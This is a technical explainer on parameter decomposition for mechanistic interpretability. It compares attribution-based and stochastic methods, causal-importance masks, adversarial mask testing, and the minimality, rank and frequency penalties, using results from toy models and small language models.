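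The gradient also underestimates the effect of large score changes when the attention weight is small. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small attention weight $\alpha$ becomes large only once the score has increased by about $\log(1/\alpha)$. For a weight of 0.001, this is an increase of 6.9, which raises the weight to 0.5, while a linear estimate from the gradient gives 0.008.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found this problem with attribution patching, which applies the same kind of estimate to activations instead of weights. In the language model Pythia-12B, it ranked many queries and keys with large true effects far too low. They corrected most of these errors by recomputing the softmax exactly and using gradients only for the rest of the network.

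They also found errors when effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises an output by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers. Its true effect is 0.1, but overestimating the indirect effect by 11% makes the estimate almost zero. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) proves that gradients can also nearly vanish when several tokens supply similar information. More attention to one token means less to the others, so the output barely changes, even if it depends heavily on what they supply together. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) notes that such errors remain an open problem.

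Braun and colleagues knew about the saturation problem and suggested better attribution methods as a remedy. The next method dropped attributions altogether.

### Causal importance and random masks

In 2025 Bushnaq and colleagues defined the causal importance $g$ of a subcomponent by how far we can ablate it on a given input. If $g = 0$, we can remove any amount of it without changing the output. If $g = 1$, we cannot remove any. To test whether a set of importances is right, they multiply each subcomponent by a mask

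$$m = g + (1-g)\,r,$$

where $r$ is a number between 0 and 1. The importance sets a lower limit on the mask. A subcomponent with $g = 1$ always stays fully on, one with $g = 0.4$ can have any mask from 0.4 to 1, and one with $g = 0$ can have any mask at all. The masked subcomponents add up to a new weight matrix,

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^\top,$$

and the network should give nearly the same output with $W'$ as with $W$, for every choice of the numbers $r$.

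Even if each subcomponent could only be fully on or fully off, 100 unneeded subcomponents would allow about $10^{30}$ combinations, which is too many to check. The stochastic method therefore draws each $r$ at random from between 0 and 1, runs the network with the masked weights, and trains to reduce the difference from the original output. For language models, this difference is the KL divergence, which is zero when both networks give every token the same probability. One draw per training step works about as well as several, because every step tests a new combination. For each token, the 2026 version also masks a random selection of the 24 matrices, from just one to all of them, and leaves the others unchanged.

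Measuring the importances would also take too many ablations, so a second network learns to predict them from the activations. In the toy models, each subcomponent had its own tiny predictor, which received only the inner product $v^\top a$. For the language model, Bushnaq and colleagues trained a single eight-layer transformer that takes the activations entering all 24 matrices and outputs 38,912 importances per token. Its dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model has. Unlike the language model, it also uses later tokens, which helps because a key often matters only when a later query matches it.

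If the predictor were trained only to preserve the output, it could set every importance to 1, and nothing would be ablated. A penalty on the importances pushes them towards zero, so they stay high only where ablation would damage the output. Most values end up close to 0 or 1, although the actual effects on the output vary by degree. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a future predictor could estimate how much each subcomponent contributes to accuracy, so that one decomposition could give both short, rough descriptions and long, accurate ones.

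### Why every combination matters

Many methods for finding circuits ablate all the unneeded components together and check the output once. This is much easier than checking it repeatedly, but it accepts decompositions that misrepresent the network.

Suppose component A adds 3 to an output and component B subtracts 3 from it. Removing both changes nothing, so both can be classed as unneeded under the single check. With independent masks, the output changes by $3(m_A - m_B)$, which ranges from −3 to 3. Setting only A's importance to 1 isn't enough, because removing B would still change the output by 3. The stricter rule therefore counts both as needed. This makes the description longer, but a description that omitted them would give a wrong prediction if someone edited only one of them.

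The other counterexample is a lookup table with one component per training example. Each component has an importance of 1 on its own example and 0 on all others, and the component that corrects the sum has an importance of 0 on every example. The table reproduces every output using one component per input, but it can be built without looking inside the network and would be useless on new inputs.

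For example, a network with a single weight might compute $f(x) = 2x$ and have three training examples. Its weight can be split into three invented components, each equal to 2, and a correcting component of −4, which sum to 2. On the first example, component 1 alone gives the right output, but turning on component 2 as well changes the output to $4x$, and adding component 3 changes it to $6x$. Under the stricter rule, none of the four components can have an importance of 0, so the decomposition no longer appears sparse.

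Braun and colleagues' assumption of parameter linearity includes the stricter rule, but their method tested the rule only indirectly, through attributions. The later methods test it directly, by using masks to ablate components.

### Combining explanations of single inputs

The stricter rule also makes it possible to combine explanations. Let $S_1$ be the set of components that input $x_1$ needs, and $S_2$ the set that $x_2$ needs. Components that belong only to $S_2$ are unneeded on $x_1$, so switching them on should not change the output there. It follows that

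$$f\Big(x_1 \,\Big|\, \sum_{c\in S_1} P_c\Big) \approx f\Big(x_1 \,\Big|\, \sum_{c\in S_1\cup S_2} P_c\Big),$$

and the same holds for $x_2$ with the roles reversed. The union of the two sets is a single set of weights that works on both inputs. A researcher could in principle keep adding inputs until the union covered a whole skill, such as closing brackets, and eventually everything the network does.

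The lookup table fails this test. Components 1 and 2 each give the correct output on their own example when used alone, but their union outputs $4x$ on both examples, which is wrong.

### Masks chosen to do the most damage

Random masks mostly test typical ablations, which can be much milder than the worst ones. For example, a decomposition might class 2,000 subcomponents as unneeded when half of them add 0.004 to an output and half subtract 0.004, so that together they contribute nothing. Random masks change the output by only about 0.05, because the amounts they remove mostly cancel. Removing only the subcomponents that subtract raises the output by 4.

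When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition with random masks alone, they could find allowed masks that made the output worse than random. The 2026 method therefore adds an adversary, an optimiser that adjusts the numbers $r$ to maximise the KL divergence. After each adjustment, it sets any $r$ below 0 to 0 and any $r$ above 1 to 1. The adversary cannot ablate a subcomponent with an importance of 1, because that mask is always 1, but it can ablate the remainder that the subcomponents leave out. Training gives the random and adversarial masks equal weight. The random masks keep training from stalling early on and from lowering average accuracy to improve the worst case.

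A test on one sentence illustrates how much the choice of masks affects an explanation. After "The princess lost", the model gives the word "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues kept the subcomponents fixed and searched for the smallest set that would still predict "her", using different masks during the search. They then measured the probability of "her" with each kind of mask:

| Masks used in the search | Subcomponents kept | Importances used as masks | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
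|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importances only | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The set of six is easy to interpret. Four of its subcomponents carry the information that a princess is female to the next word, and the other two detect the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. The six also predict "her" correctly when "lady" replaces "princess". But they give "her" a much higher probability than the full model does, which suggests that they leave out whatever supports other words. They are sufficient for the prediction but only a small part of what the model does to reach it. A search with random masks alone kept 14 subcomponents, which failed against the adversary just as badly.

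The set of 150 subcomponents is also incomplete, because the adversary still lowers the probability to 0.443. For "The prince lost his crown", the search kept 160 subcomponents, 95 of which also appear at the same positions in the princess set. If both sets were robust enough, their union of 215 subcomponents should work for both sentences.

Milder masks can also hide the importance of a part that the search kept. For the text "< u , v >", the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing the output subcomponents of the second attention layer at the position of "v" lowers this to 0.015. In the set that the search found for this prediction, the same removal left the probability close to 1 when the importances served as masks. With adversarial masks, it fell to 0.021, close to the real model's 0.015. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that this problem affects much of the research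 on finding subnetworks, most of which doesn't use an adversary.

### When the adversary exploits noise

An adversary with complete freedom would also make good decompositions fail, because it could remove only the inactive circuits whose interference has the same sign. In the earlier example with 2,000 circuits and four of them active, the typical error was 0.17 relative to a signal of 1, which is about what we would get if each inactive circuit added or subtracted 0.004 at random. Removing only the circuits that subtract would raise the error to about 4 and ruin the computation.

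To pass such a test, a decomposition would have to count nearly all 2,000 circuits as needed on every input. That would defeat its purpose, since the network is hardly using most of them. The arithmetic is the same as in the example of the hidden subcomponents, so we can't tell from a single input whether the adversary found a real flaw or only exploited noise.

Testing the same masks on several inputs can help separate the two cases. The sign of a circuit's interference depends on which other circuits are active, so masks that remove exactly the negative interference on one input remove a random mixture of positive and negative interference on the next. A real flaw should do damage on many inputs with the same masks. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same $r$ for many inputs. By a rough calculation, if the signs are independent and the adversary pushes the output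 in the same direction on 128 inputs, it can shift each output by only about 0.3 instead of 4.

They justify this by how people would use a decomposition. Someone who wanted to erase a model's knowledge of biology would remove the same subcomponents for all inputs. This choice would be very unlikely to match the noise on an unrelated text, and if it did, the model would do worse only on that text.

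Ideally, each subcomponent would have one $r$ for the whole dataset, but that would take too much computation. For evaluation, the researchers share $r$ across a batch of texts. In training, every position in every text of the batch has its own $r$, and the adversary carries these values over when new texts replace the old ones. It makes only three updates per batch, so it can adapt little to any particular text. The princess test used a single sentence, so $r$ could not be shared across texts. In that test, the adversary could change only the masks of subcomponents that the predictor had marked as needed somewhere in processing the sentence, and all others received random masks.

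### How robust the language model's decomposition is

Bushnaq and colleagues measured the robustness of their main decomposition on 128 texts of 512 tokens each. They started the adversary afresh and gave it between 20 and 320 optimisation steps:

| Optimisation steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, random masks on random selections of the matrices gave a divergence of about 0.24. A model that assigned equal probability to all 50,277 tokens would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the masked model is much worse than this uniform model because it assigns almost no probability to tokens that are likely under the original model. After 20 steps, the text it generates is still not complete nonsense.

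The adversary changed only the remainder and subcomponents that the decomposition had classed as unneeded. By the strict definition, many of these classifications are therefore wrong, at least when the subcomponents are taken as a group. Noise on individual texts probably does not explain all of the damage, because the same $r$ had to work on 128 texts. Bushnaq and colleagues do not expect or want complete robustness, but they think training with a better adversary could make the decomposition much more robust.

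They have no firm answer to how much would be enough. They suggest considering which ablations people will actually perform, and whether any of these are likely to be among the harmful ones. By this standard, the decomposition may already be good enough for small edits. It is less clearly good enough for combining explanations, since each union is a new combination of components and building up to the whole network would take very many unions.

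### The threshold in a transcoder

Transcoders deal with interference more simply, because their nonlinearity sets weak readings to zero before they can affect the output. In the pentagon model, a feature at full strength produces a reading of 0.31 along each neighbouring direction. A threshold of 0.4 would remove both false readings, but it would also remove the neighbouring features themselves whenever they were weaker than 0.4.

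Parameter components have no threshold of their own. Braun and colleagues point out that the attributions act as the threshold in their method, because only the highest-ranked components are used in the second forward pass. With random and adversarial masks, unneeded subcomponents can stay partly or fully on, so their interference remains. The network's original nonlinearities have to remove this interference, as they do in normal operation, and the masks test whether they succeed.

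A threshold takes much less compute because it needs no predictor or adversary. But it measures only how strong a signal is, and the model might not use a strong signal. For example, a latent that read the same direction as the query subcomponent for linking verbs would be active on the verb in "he was", where the model usually does not need that subcomponent.

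## Minimality: training for few active components per input

Minimality requires that a network need as few components as possible on each input. As with latents, gradient descent can't minimize the count directly because the count provides no useful gradient. Braun and colleagues therefore fixed the count in advance and trained the components to reproduce the network's output within that limit. Bushnaq and colleagues instead let the count vary and added a penalty for each subcomponent the network needs.

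### One training step with a fixed count

The attribution-based method begins each step by running the original network on a batch of inputs and using gradients to score every component on every input. It then keeps the highest scores across the batch, an average of $k$ per input. Because $k$ is an average, an input with three active features can use three components, and an input with none can use none.

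For the superposition model with five features, Braun and colleagues used batches of 2,048 inputs and $k = 0.211$, so the method kept 432 scores per batch. Each feature is active in 5% of inputs, so a batch contains about 512 feature activations. The 432 scores cover all but the weakest of these, which hardly affect the output.

For each input $x$, the method adds up the kept components to get a new set of weights,

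$$\kappa(x) = \sum_c s_c(x)\, P_c,$$

where $s_c(x)$ is 1 if component $c$ was kept and 0 otherwise. It runs the network a second time with these weights and measures how far the output is from the original:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{minimality}} = D\big(f(x \mid \theta^*),\, f(x \mid \kappa(x))\big).$$

$D$ can be the squared error or the KL divergence. Gradient descent then adjusts the components to reduce $D$, the faithfulness loss, and a penalty on rank.

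All the sparsity comes from selecting a few components and requiring them to produce the whole output. The minimality loss itself does not count active components. It trains only the selected components to account for more of the output, so they tend to score higher on similar inputs later and thus specialise. Other components stop being selected early in training and never score high enough to return, so the researchers gave the compressed computation model 130 components for its 100 functions.

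The kept components could also produce the right output through a different computation from the original network's. For the compressed computation models, Braun and colleagues therefore trained the components so that the second run also matched the original activations after the ReLU. They did not want to match activations everywhere, because the components would then have to reproduce noise that unneeded circuits in superposition add and a later ReLU removes. They consider the right balance between these two concerns an open problem.

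### When k is too high or too low

In the compressed computation model, each of the 100 inputs is active 1% of the time, so one is active on average. This makes $k = 1$ seem the natural choice, but a fixed $k$ doesn't adjust to the number of active inputs, which varies from batch to batch.

Braun and colleagues chose $k = 1.28$ so that a batch would almost never contain more active features than slots for active components. Most batches therefore had spare slots, which the method had to fill, and it filled them by spreading some functions over several components. When they allowed only one active component on inputs with a single active feature, the errors were large for a noticeable minority of the functions.

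With $k = 1$, fewer functions were spread out in this way, but more components computed two functions in full. About half of all batches now had more active features than places, and a component that computes two functions needs only one place when both features are active on the same input. The rank penalty is not always strong enough to prevent such mergers. Forcing each component to have rank one in each layer worked better in the two-layer model. Components could no longer merge two functions, and few functions were split even at $k = 1.28$.

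The best $k$ can differ from the average number of active features. In the superposition model with 40 features, two are active on average, yet Braun and colleagues got good results with $k = 1$. They could search for a suitable value because they knew what the decomposition should look like, but nobody knows in advance how many mechanisms a language model needs for a given input.

### A penalty on importance

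The stochastic method has no $k$. In each step, small predictors estimate every subcomponent's causal importance $g$, and the network runs with random masks, first in all matrices at once and then in one matrix at a time. Training updates the subcomponents and the predictors together, to reduce the output errors, the faithfulness loss and a penalty on the importances:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}} = \sum_{l}\sum_{c} \left|g_c^l(x)\right|^p.$$

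A coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. Each importance settles at the point where lowering it further would hurt accuracy more than it would reduce the penalty.

Suppose a subcomponent contributes $a$ to an output and $p = 1$. With masks drawn evenly between $g$ and 1, the mean squared error is $a^2(1-g)^2/3$. If we add the penalty $\beta g$ and minimise the total, we get

$$g = 1 - \frac{3\beta}{2a^2},$$

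or 0 where this is negative. For the five-feature model, Bushnaq and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.003. With these two terms alone, a contribution of 1 would get an importance of 0.996, a contribution of 0.1 would get 0.55, and anything below about 0.067 would get 0. The coefficient therefore determines how large an effect must be before it counts.

Choosing $\beta$ is easier than choosing $k$. If unneeded subcomponents had no effect and training had no noise, any $\beta$ above zero would favour the right decomposition, however many components each input needed. Mistakes are also easier to correct, because random masks leave most unneeded subcomponents partly on. These subcomponents still affect the output and receive gradients, whereas top-k selection cuts them off completely.

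A badly chosen $\beta$ still causes problems. In the compressed computation model, a low value left several subcomponents of the input matrix active for the same feature. A high value pushed the importances of needed subcomponents well below 1, raised the output error, and split the output matrix into about 100 subcomponents instead of 50.

In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues traced most of that last problem to a detail of the code. The earlier predictors could return slightly negative importances, which allowed masks below zero. Once the masks could no longer be negative, the extra splitting largely disappeared.

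For language models, they still list $\beta$ among the settings that need the most tuning. If it is too high, the decomposition collapses and reconstructs the output poorly, and if it is too low, too many subcomponents stay active. In their final training step, the sparsity penalties added about 0.2 to the loss, compared with about 0.4 from the output errors. With 205 needed subcomponents per token, the penalty is roughly 0.001 per subcomponent, so a subcomponent is worth keeping only if it lowers the KL divergence by about that much.

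### Why the exponent falls from 2.0 to 0.4

The exponent $p$ determines how closely the penalty resembles a count. A true count would charge 1 for every importance above zero:

| Importance | Penalty at $p = 2$ | Penalty at $p = 1$ | Penalty at $p = 0.4$ | True count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

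At $p = 2$, small importances add almost nothing to the penalty. Two thousand subcomponents with an importance of 0.01 would together add 0.2, less than a single subcomponent with an importance of 1. At $p = 0.4$ they would add about 317. A low exponent is therefore much better at removing subcomponents that matter only slightly.

However, Bushnaq and colleagues observe that training is easier with a high exponent. The slope of the penalty suggests a reason. At an importance of 0.01, the slope is 0.02 for $p = 2$ and 6.3 for $p = 0.4$. Early in training, the subcomponents do not yet match any mechanism, so few of them clearly matter. A low exponent would push many importances to zero before the subcomponents had learned anything useful.

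The adversarial method therefore starts at $p = 2.0$ and lowers the exponent linearly to 0.4 over the run. For the language model, the exponent passed 1 at step 250,000 of 400,000. L0 starts high and falls steadily as the exponent drops, so early in training it predicts its final value poorly, and the value of the penalty is a better predictor.

An exponent above 1 would be a bad choice for the latents of a dictionary because training would reward pointless duplication. Replacing one latent of strength 1 with two copies of strength 0.5 leaves the output unchanged but lowers the penalty at $p = 2$ from 1 to 0.5. Splitting a needed subcomponent in half instead doubles the penalty, because the network needs both halves and each has an importance of 1. This is why the stochastic method could use $p = 2$ in most of its toy experiments.

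### Recovering mechanisms that are known

In the superposition models, the right components are the columns of the weight matrix. The table compares the learned columns with the true ones by direction (cosine similarity) and by length (learned length divided by true length). The last two models have an identity matrix between the two steps.

| Model | Attribution-based: direction | Attribution-based: length | Stochastic: direction | Stochastic: length |
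|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 features, 2 dimensions, identity | failed | failed | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions, identity | failed | failed | 1.000 | 1.031 |

The attribution-based method found the directions but made the columns 6% to 11% too short. Its rank penalty also penalises the size of the weights, so shrinking a component can lower the loss. The stochastic method penalises only importances, which limit the masks but do not shrink the subcomponents.

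The compressed computation model is a harder test because its 100 functions share 50 neurons. Braun and colleagues found a component for each function that used the same neurons as the original network.

When they ablated random halves of the components, the error rose sharply if the ablated half included the components for the active inputs. Even when it didn't, the errors formed two clusters, one low and one high. The high errors came from ablating components that also contained part of a second function that was in use.

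A second version of the model divides the 50 neurons between two layers. The method again found components that compute single functions, now with weights in both layers, and the ablation test gave similar results. But more of the components computed two functions than in the first version.

The method was also fragile. Braun and colleagues built a two-layer network by hand to compute four wave-shaped functions, each with its own switch and its own ten neurons. Small changes in the method's settings gave very different decompositions of this network. Even in the example they selected from many runs, some of the weights of two functions were in the wrong components.

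Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the compressed computation tests with the stochastic method and added a three-layer version with 102 functions and 51 neurons. The attribution-based method had struggled with anything deeper than two layers. In all three versions, the stochastic method found one group of input weights for each function. In the single-layer model, an input with one active feature needed only that feature's subcomponent of the input matrix, which showed no sign of mixing in a second function.

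The single-layer result is weaker evidence than the results from the deeper models. The researchers allowed exactly 100 subcomponents per matrix in the single-layer model, so the method could not have found more than one per function. They allowed 400 or 500 per matrix in the deeper models, and the method still used only about as many as there were functions.

Vigouroux and Sharkey later ran a related test on the single-layer model. They used their targeted method to look for the mechanisms behind just three of the 100 inputs, and it found exactly three. This required only five subcomponents per matrix and about 500 training steps instead of 2,500.

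The two main methods gave different results on whether the output matrix splits by function, and Bushnaq and colleagues attribute this to the earlier method's choice of $k$. A rough count supports their explanation. On average, one feature is active per input, and 63% of inputs have at least one active feature. If each active feature needs its own component, and the whole output matrix is one more component used whenever any feature is active, an average input needs 1.63 components. The earlier method set $k = 1.28$, which is too low for that decomposition.

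However, Bushnaq and colleagues did not know the right answer for this matrix beforehand. They had considered both possibilities and decided which was right after seeing their decomposition. They also point out that this decomposition follows the original network's use of its neurons more closely. Even so, the output matrix is weaker evidence than the superposition models, where the right answer was clear from the start.

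The stochastic method had other failures. In the two- and three-layer models, the results depended on the random starting values. In the two-layer model, the learned subcomponents made the neurons' contributions slightly too large, and the researchers could not explain why. They also had no procedure for grouping subcomponents into components. They could recognise the 50 pieces of the output matrix as one mechanism because the models were simple.

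*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* applied the stochastic method to a small attention network with a known two-step task. A special token appears twice in a sequence, and the network must repeat whatever followed it the first time. To do this, the network must attend from the token after the first special token back to that special token, then attend from the second special token to the token that followed the first, and copy it. The decomposition found one subcomponent in each of the five query, key and value matrices that handle these steps, and 11 in the value matrix that copies the token. About five of the 11 were active at a time, probably because one direction cannot distinguish 128 possible tokens.

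### A low count is built into the loss

These methods are trained to find few active components, so finding few is weak evidence that a network works that way. With top-k selection, researchers choose the number of active components, so it isn't a finding. With a penalty, they can lower the number by raising $\beta$. Cao and colleagues, for example, trained decompositions of GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2b and Qwen-3-8b to the same average of 32 active components. That average comes from how they trained the decompositions and is no reason to think the three models are equally sparse.

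A count of active components is informative when the output is preserved without the others. In the 67-million-parameter language model, the average token needs 205 subcomponents, or about nine per matrix, although most of these matrices could have several hundred independent directions. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the subcomponents with an importance above zero, the cross-entropy loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training compute. These subcomponents therefore preserve much of the model's behaviour but lose a good deal of what it learned later.

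Bushnaq and colleagues note that they could easily train the needed subcomponents alone to reconstruct the output almost perfectly. They left this objective out of the loss because, with it, the subcomponents could learn to imitate the output without capturing more of the original computation.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* warns that training can write a new, smaller circuit into unused subcomponents, which lowers the number of active subcomponents but no longer explains the original model. This risk is greatest when a decomposition covers few inputs, because most subcomponents are then unused. The paper's decomposition of GPT-2 small on two sentences about athletes had only 96 active subcomponents. To make a substitute circuit less likely, the researchers also tested the subcomponents in random subsets of the layers, keeping the original weights in the rest of the model. They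 add that an attention layer with no active subcomponents in its queries and keys still attends, but equally to every token.

Some evidence suggests that the penalty does not force every mechanism to look sparse. In the superposition models with an identity matrix, the whole matrix is needed on almost every input, and the stochastic method marked all of the matrix's subcomponents as needed. It did the same for the output matrix of the compressed computation model, so 50 subcomponents were active for a single active feature. Bushnaq and colleagues suggested extending this check to language models by inserting an identity matrix and testing whether the decomposition recovers it as a single dense component.

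Better evidence comes from predictions that training did not reward. A 12-layer language model completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd", the usual abbreviations in Python code. Vigouroux and Sharkey picked two pairs of subcomponents, each with one subcomponent specific to the numpy phrase and one specific to the pandas phrase. Within each pair, they swapped the directions that the subcomponents write. If the subcomponents stored these associations, the model should now complete the numpy phrase with "pd" and the pandas phrase with "np". It did, including in ordinary code, and its predictions for most other tokens barely changed. The researchers tried the swap only on these two pairs, and they describe short memorised phrases as relatively easy to edit.

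## Simplicity: keeping each component small

Keeping the number of needed components low is easy if components can be any size. For example, a single component equal to the whole network passes the tests for faithfulness and minimality, even though it doesn't split the network.

Minimality can even favour leaving the matrix whole over a good decomposition. In the toy model with five features, each active on 5% of inputs, an average input needs 0.25 of the five columns. If the whole matrix is one component, the network needs it whenever any feature is active, which happens on 22.6% of inputs, so the average is 0.226 components. This average is lower because the whole matrix counts only once when two or more features are active together.

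Parameter decomposition has a third requirement, simplicity, which limits how much computational machinery each component contains. Researchers have measured simplicity by rank, by a fixed limit on rank, and by how often the network uses a component.

### Total rank

Braun and colleagues add up the ranks of all the matrices in the active components:

$$\sum_{c} s_c(x) \sum_{l} \mathrm{rank}(P_{c,l}),$$

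where $P_{c,l}$ is the part of component $c$ that lies in weight matrix $l$, and $s_c(x)$ is 1 if the component is active on input $x$ and 0 otherwise. A large component costs nothing on inputs that don't use it.

In the five-feature model, this measure reverses the ranking:

| Decomposition | Components needed per input | Total rank needed per input |
|---|---|---|
| The whole matrix | 0.226 | 0.452 |
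| Five columns | 0.250 | 0.250 |

If the loss is a weighted sum of the two numbers, it is lower for the columns when the weight on one unit of rank is more than about 12% of the weight on one component. Braun and colleagues control this trade-off with a coefficient $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0$ all components merge into the original network, and at very large values every component has rank one.

The theory of computation in superposition gives a reason to expect components to have low rank. In its construction for packing circuits into a larger network, a circuit of width 8 adds a term of rank at most 8 to each weight matrix, even when the matrix has 4,096 rows and columns.

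Like L0, rank changes only in jumps, so Braun and colleagues replace it with a penalty based on the Schatten norm. The penalty raises each singular value of a matrix to a power $p$ between 0 and 1 and adds up the results. Rank is the number of nonzero singular values, and the penalty approximates this count when $p$ is small. With $p = 0.5$, the penalty is 2 for a matrix with two singular values of 1, but about 1.41 for a matrix with one singular value of 2.

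Computing the singular values of every component at every training step would be slow, so Braun and colleagues store each component as a sum of outer products $u_m v_m^\top$ and use the product of the two vectors' lengths, $\|u_m\|\,\|v_m\|$, in place of each singular value. Training then pushes these vectors towards the component's singular vectors.

Halving a matrix leaves its rank unchanged but lowers the penalty by 29% at $p = 0.5$. This effect probably contributed to the short columns in the superposition models. The shrinkage conflicts with faithfulness, because other components then have to supply the missing weight. Braun and colleagues compare the problem to one in sparse autoencoders, whose latents also tend to be too weak.

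### A limit of rank one

Bushnaq and colleagues limited every subcomponent in the stochastic method to rank one in a single matrix, so the method has no simplicity loss. This removed both the shrinkage and a coefficient that needed tuning.

If every subcomponent has rank one, the number needed equals their total rank, so the penalty on causal importance still accounts for both. A single component can no longer contain the whole five-feature matrix, because building that matrix takes two subcomponents.

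The drawback is that a mechanism of higher rank, such as the output matrix of the compressed computation model, is split into pieces whose individual directions are arbitrary. Researchers then have to group these pieces.

Arbitrary pieces could also make decompositions inconsistent. Vigouroux and Sharkey tested this by decomposing the 67-million-parameter language model for "import numpy as", for "import pandas as", and for both prompts together. The joint decomposition should contain the pieces from both separate decompositions, except for higher-rank mechanisms. If each prompt uses a different direction of a two-dimensional mechanism, the joint decomposition may split it along other directions.

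Of the 77 subcomponents in the joint decomposition, 69 closely matched a subcomponent from at least one of the single-prompt decompositions. Arbitrary cuts were therefore at most a minor problem here, though two short prompts use only a small part of the model.

### Two mechanisms in one rank-one piece

A rank-one piece can still do more than one job. Suppose one mechanism reads $v_1$, another reads $v_2$, and both write $u$. Their sum is

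$$u v_1^\top + u v_2^\top = u\,(v_1 + v_2)^\top,$$

which also has rank one. Braun and colleagues had argued that a good decomposition would find separate mechanisms for cats and for cars, and a "cat or car" mechanism only if the network really had one. A limit on rank cannot guarantee this when both mechanisms write the same direction.

*Ping pong computation in superposition* gives a clean example. Each pair of blocks has its own circuit, so eight one-neuron blocks give $8 \times 8 = 64$ circuits, exactly one of which is active at a time. In the version Bushnaq and colleagues describe, each layer is 21 neurons wide because it also needs neurons for the codes that select the blocks.

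The weights between the two sets of blocks form an 8 × 8 matrix, and each circuit uses a single entry. The matrix can be split into eight rank-one pieces, one per column, instead of the more obvious 64 pieces with one entry each. Each column contains the eight circuits that start at the same block.

Suppose the active circuit runs from block 3 to block 5. If we decompose the matrix into columns, the network needs column 3, which sends a signal to all eight target blocks. A large negative bias silences every target except block 5, so the other seven entries have no effect. If we decompose the matrix into single entries, the network needs only the entry that connects the two blocks. Either way, the network needs one piece for this input, all the pieces sum to the matrix, and we can ablate the unneeded ones in any combination. Decomposing the matrix into its eight rows would work equally well.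 None of the losses so far favours the 64 separate circuits over eight pieces that each contain eight circuits.

Something similar seems to happen in trained networks, where some subcomponents appeared to do one job for positive inputs and another for negative ones. This observation helped motivate a new penalty. The penalty may not have removed the problem completely, because Bushnaq and colleagues still warn the AI model labeling the final subcomponents that positive and negative responses can have distinct roles.

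### A penalty on frequency

A piece that does two jobs is in use more often than a piece that does one. The adversarial method therefore adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than a subcomponent's frequency of use. For a batch with $N$ token positions, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c s_c \log_2(1 + s_c), \qquad s_c = \sum_{\text{positions}} |g_c|^p,$$

where $g_c$ is the causal importance of subcomponent $c$ at each position. If every importance is 0 or 1, $s_c$ is the number of positions that need the subcomponent.

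Consider a batch of 1,000 positions in which one component does two jobs, each on 250 positions. The table compares it with two separate components, leaving out the division by $N$:

| | Minimality | Frequency penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One component, used 500 times | 500 | $500 \log_2 501 \approx 4{,}484$ |
| Two components, each used 250 times | 500 | $2 \times 250 \log_2 251 \approx 3{,}986$ |

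Both decompositions have the same minimality score, but the frequency penalty is 11% lower for the one with two separate components. Halving the number of uses lowers the logarithm by almost 1, so the split reduces the penalty by nearly one unit per use. Splitting a ping pong column into its eight circuits reduces it by about three units per use if the circuits are equally common.

Cutting a single mechanism in half would double the frequency penalty, just as it doubles the minimality score, because all 500 positions would need both halves. If the frequency penalty is weighted half as heavily as minimality, as in the language model, splitting a component is still worthwhile when fewer than about 43 of the 500 positions need both pieces.

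Faithfulness and the ablation tests limit how far the penalty can split a general mechanism by context, such as into one copy for code and another for English. A piece responds only to a direction in the activations, so if the same signal lies along the same direction $v$ in both contexts, no piece can respond to it in code but not in English. Splitting works only if the activations themselves differ between the contexts.

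In the language model, most of the pressure towards sparsity comes from the frequency penalty. Its coefficient is 0.0001, compared with 0.0002 for minimality, but it also includes a logarithm that grows with the number of positions where a subcomponent is needed. For a subcomponent needed at only one of the 32,768 positions in a training batch, the two penalties total 0.0003 for that use. At 1% of positions, they total about 0.0010 per use, four fifths of it from the frequency penalty. For the query subcomponent for recent tokens, which matters on 96.7% of tokens, they total about 0.0017 per use.

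The two coefficients therefore have to be tuned together. Bushnaq and colleagues advise starting with a frequency coefficient half as large as the minimality coefficient, and lowering the minimality coefficient if the frequency coefficient is raised. If the frequency penalty is too weak, training tends to produce fewer subcomponents that each serve several functions. They justify the logarithm by the number of bits needed to specify a frequently used component precisely, but they chose it largely by experiment and aren't confident that it is the best option.

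Frequency of use is also an indirect measure of simplicity, because even a complicated mechanism can be used rarely. The penalty helps because merging unrelated mechanisms raises the frequency, but it penalizes a simple component as much as a merged one if the network uses both equally often.

### Mechanisms spread over several layers

Rank depends on how an architecture divides its weights into matrices. For example, adding an identity matrix to the five-feature model doesn't change its output, but an input with one active feature then needs three subcomponents instead of one.

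Measured complexity also rises when a network spreads a computation over several layers. In the compressed computation models, each function has one input subcomponent per layer, so dividing the neurons between two or three layers doubles or triples the measured complexity of each function's input weights, although the task hardly changes.

Decomposition methods that minimise these counts are therefore biased towards mechanisms that fit in one layer. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that both the attribution-based and the stochastic method have this bias. The methods can still find mechanisms that span layers, as they did in the compressed computation models, but they penalise these mechanisms more.

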